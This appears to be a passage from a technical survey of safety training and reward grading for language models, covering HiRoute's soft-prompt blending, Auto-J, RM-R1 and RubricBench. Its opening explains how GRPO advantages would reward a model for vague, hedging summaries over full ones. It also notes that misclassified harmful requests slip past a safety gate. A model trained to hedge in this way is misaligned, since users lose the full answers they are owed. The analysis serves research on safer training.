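GRPO still rewards hedging. Suppose a group at 60/40 has four full summaries, two refusals and two vague summaries, with the scores in the first table. The advantages are about +0.23 for a full summary, −1.61 for a refusal and +1.15 for a vague summary, so training would reinforce each vague summary five times as strongly as each full one.

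### Blending instructions while the model is running

*HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a blend of "soft prompts" to guide a language model's answers after the model has been trained. A soft prompt works like an added instruction but consists of learned numbers instead of words. HiRoute leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small router along with soft prompts for four kinds of risk: cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence. It therefore doesn't choose rewards, but it has to solve the same sorting problem.

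The router first estimates the probability that a request is safe. If that probability is above 95%, the request goes to the model with no added instruction. Otherwise, the router scores each kind of risk and mixes the four soft prompts in proportion to the scores. A request for a plan to steal a customer's bank details might score 0.6 for cybercrime, 0.9 for economic crime, 0.9 for privacy and 0 for violence. Dividing each score by the total of 2.4 gives weights of 25%, 37.5%, 37.5% and 0%.

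This division removes information about the router's confidence. If all four scores are 0.1, each soft prompt gets a weight of 25%, just as it would if all four were 0.9. A request that fits none of the categories therefore gets an average of four instructions, and perhaps none of them suits it.

HiRoute deals with this by adding a shared soft prompt for every request that doesn't count as safe. The results below are averages over three safety tests with Mistral 7B, an older open model.

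| Version | Safe answers | Helpfulness of safe answers (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No soft prompts | 53.2% | 7.3 |
| Equal mix of the four soft prompts | 65.2% | 7.1 |
| Mix chosen by the router | 69.8% | 7.4 |
| Mix chosen by the router, plus the shared soft prompt | 93.2% | 7.4 |

Sorting by risk added less than five points of safety over an equal mix, which needs no sorting, while the shared soft prompt added more than 23. In another comparison, a shared soft prompt alone made 91.5% of answers safe, but their helpfulness score was only 5.3. The categories seem to matter mainly for what the model can offer besides a refusal, such as advice on protecting an account.

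The shared soft prompt makes a wrong category less dangerous. With Mistral, the router's F1 for recognizing the four kinds of risk was only 68.3%, yet more than 90% of the answers were safe. Rule-based rewards have a similar safeguard, since all three rubrics penalize disallowed content. When rewards are blended, it also makes sense to keep such rules outside the blend so that no mixture of categories can weaken them.

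If the router classifies a harmful request as safe, that request bypasses the shared soft prompt. Raising the threshold for "safe" from 50% to 95% increased safe answers on validation data from 82.0% to 95.0% but lowered the grade-school mathematics score by 2.5 points. HiRoute therefore still has an all-or-nothing gate in front of the blend, and the gate's errors matter more than the blend's.

The evidence is limited because GPT-5.4 judged the answers and people checked only 20 of them. Chen and colleagues also didn't give the model deliberately wrong weights, so the equal mix is the closest they came to testing a poor router.

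### Sorting by task type

Outside safety, the categories usually describe the task. Good poems and good code have little in common, so a grader may need different criteria for each. Auto-J, a grading model with 13 billion parameters, is an early example of this approach. Its paper, *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023), defines 58 scenarios, from song lyrics to code correction, and lists 332 criteria for them. An event plan, for instance, should be clear, feasible, creative and thorough. Some basic criteria, such as accuracy and harmlessness, apply to many scenarios.

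The classifier that sorted the training prompts chose the right scenario for only 72.55% of test prompts. That error rate could be disastrous in a safety gate, but here the wrong criteria often still favor the better answer. If a request for a blog post is classified as "social media post", an accurate, well-written text should still beat a careless one. W in the break-even formula is then negative. It can become positive when two tasks call for opposite qualities. For example, a request to simplify a text might be classified as "language polishing", whose criteria could favor a version that is more elegant but harder to read.

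The researchers' method of producing training data also reduced the damage from wrong categories. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers and was given the scenario's criteria, but it was instructed to ignore any that didn't fit and add others that did. The researchers then discarded every comparison in which GPT-4 disagreed with an existing human preference. This removes comparisons where a wrong category led to a wrong verdict, but a right verdict with poor reasons can get through.

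Even when a prompt was sorted correctly, the scenario's criteria could make GPT-4's critique of a single answer too narrow. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 write one critique with the criteria and one without, then combine them. They also left the criteria out of Auto-J's own input, because versions that received them tended to paraphrase them instead of judging the answer. *Praetor* (Leng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) moved to criteria for each individual case, much as DiagSafe did for safety.

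*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of reward models that classify each task as "reasoning" or "chat" before comparing two answers. For a reasoning task, the model solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its solution. For a chat task, a category that includes safety questions, it writes a weighted rubric for the prompt and uses it to compare the answers. In training, the model receives a reward of 1 if it picks the same answer as the reference label and −1 otherwise, with no separate reward for choosing the right category.

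The researchers measured how adding the sorting step to a model with 32 billion parameters affected its percentage of correct preferences on RewardBench.

| Type of task | Without sorting | With sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.0 | 92.3 |
| Difficult chat | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| Safety | 90.8 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning | 94.2 | 96.3 |
| Average | 90.1 | 90.8 |

Sorting helped mainly with reasoning, where the model now had to solve the problem before judging. The other changes were under one point and could easily be chance. The study doesn't test deliberately wrong categories, but if a math problem were labeled "chat", the model might write a rubric about clarity and prefer a well-explained wrong answer. If a chat question were labeled "reasoning", the model would probably favor whichever answer resembled its own.

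One published example shows how a rubric can make up for a coarse category. A user asks about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The question could count as "reasoning" because it needs medical knowledge, or as "chat" because it is simple and factual. RM-R1 chose "chat" but gave accuracy the largest weight in its rubric (40%), noticed that one answer listed atypical symptoms, and preferred the other. A version without the initial training on worked examples also chose "chat", but it looked mainly at relevance and organization and preferred the less accurate answer. Since both models chose the same category, the difference came from the criteria each one wrote.

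A grader that writes its own criteria can write bad ones. *RubricBench* (2026) measures this by running the same rubric-based judges once with criteria they generate and once with criteria written by people, and by comparing the two sets rule by rule. A developer who replaces category rubrics with rubrics for single prompts needs such a check, because thousands of machine-written rubrics are much harder to review than three written by a policy team.
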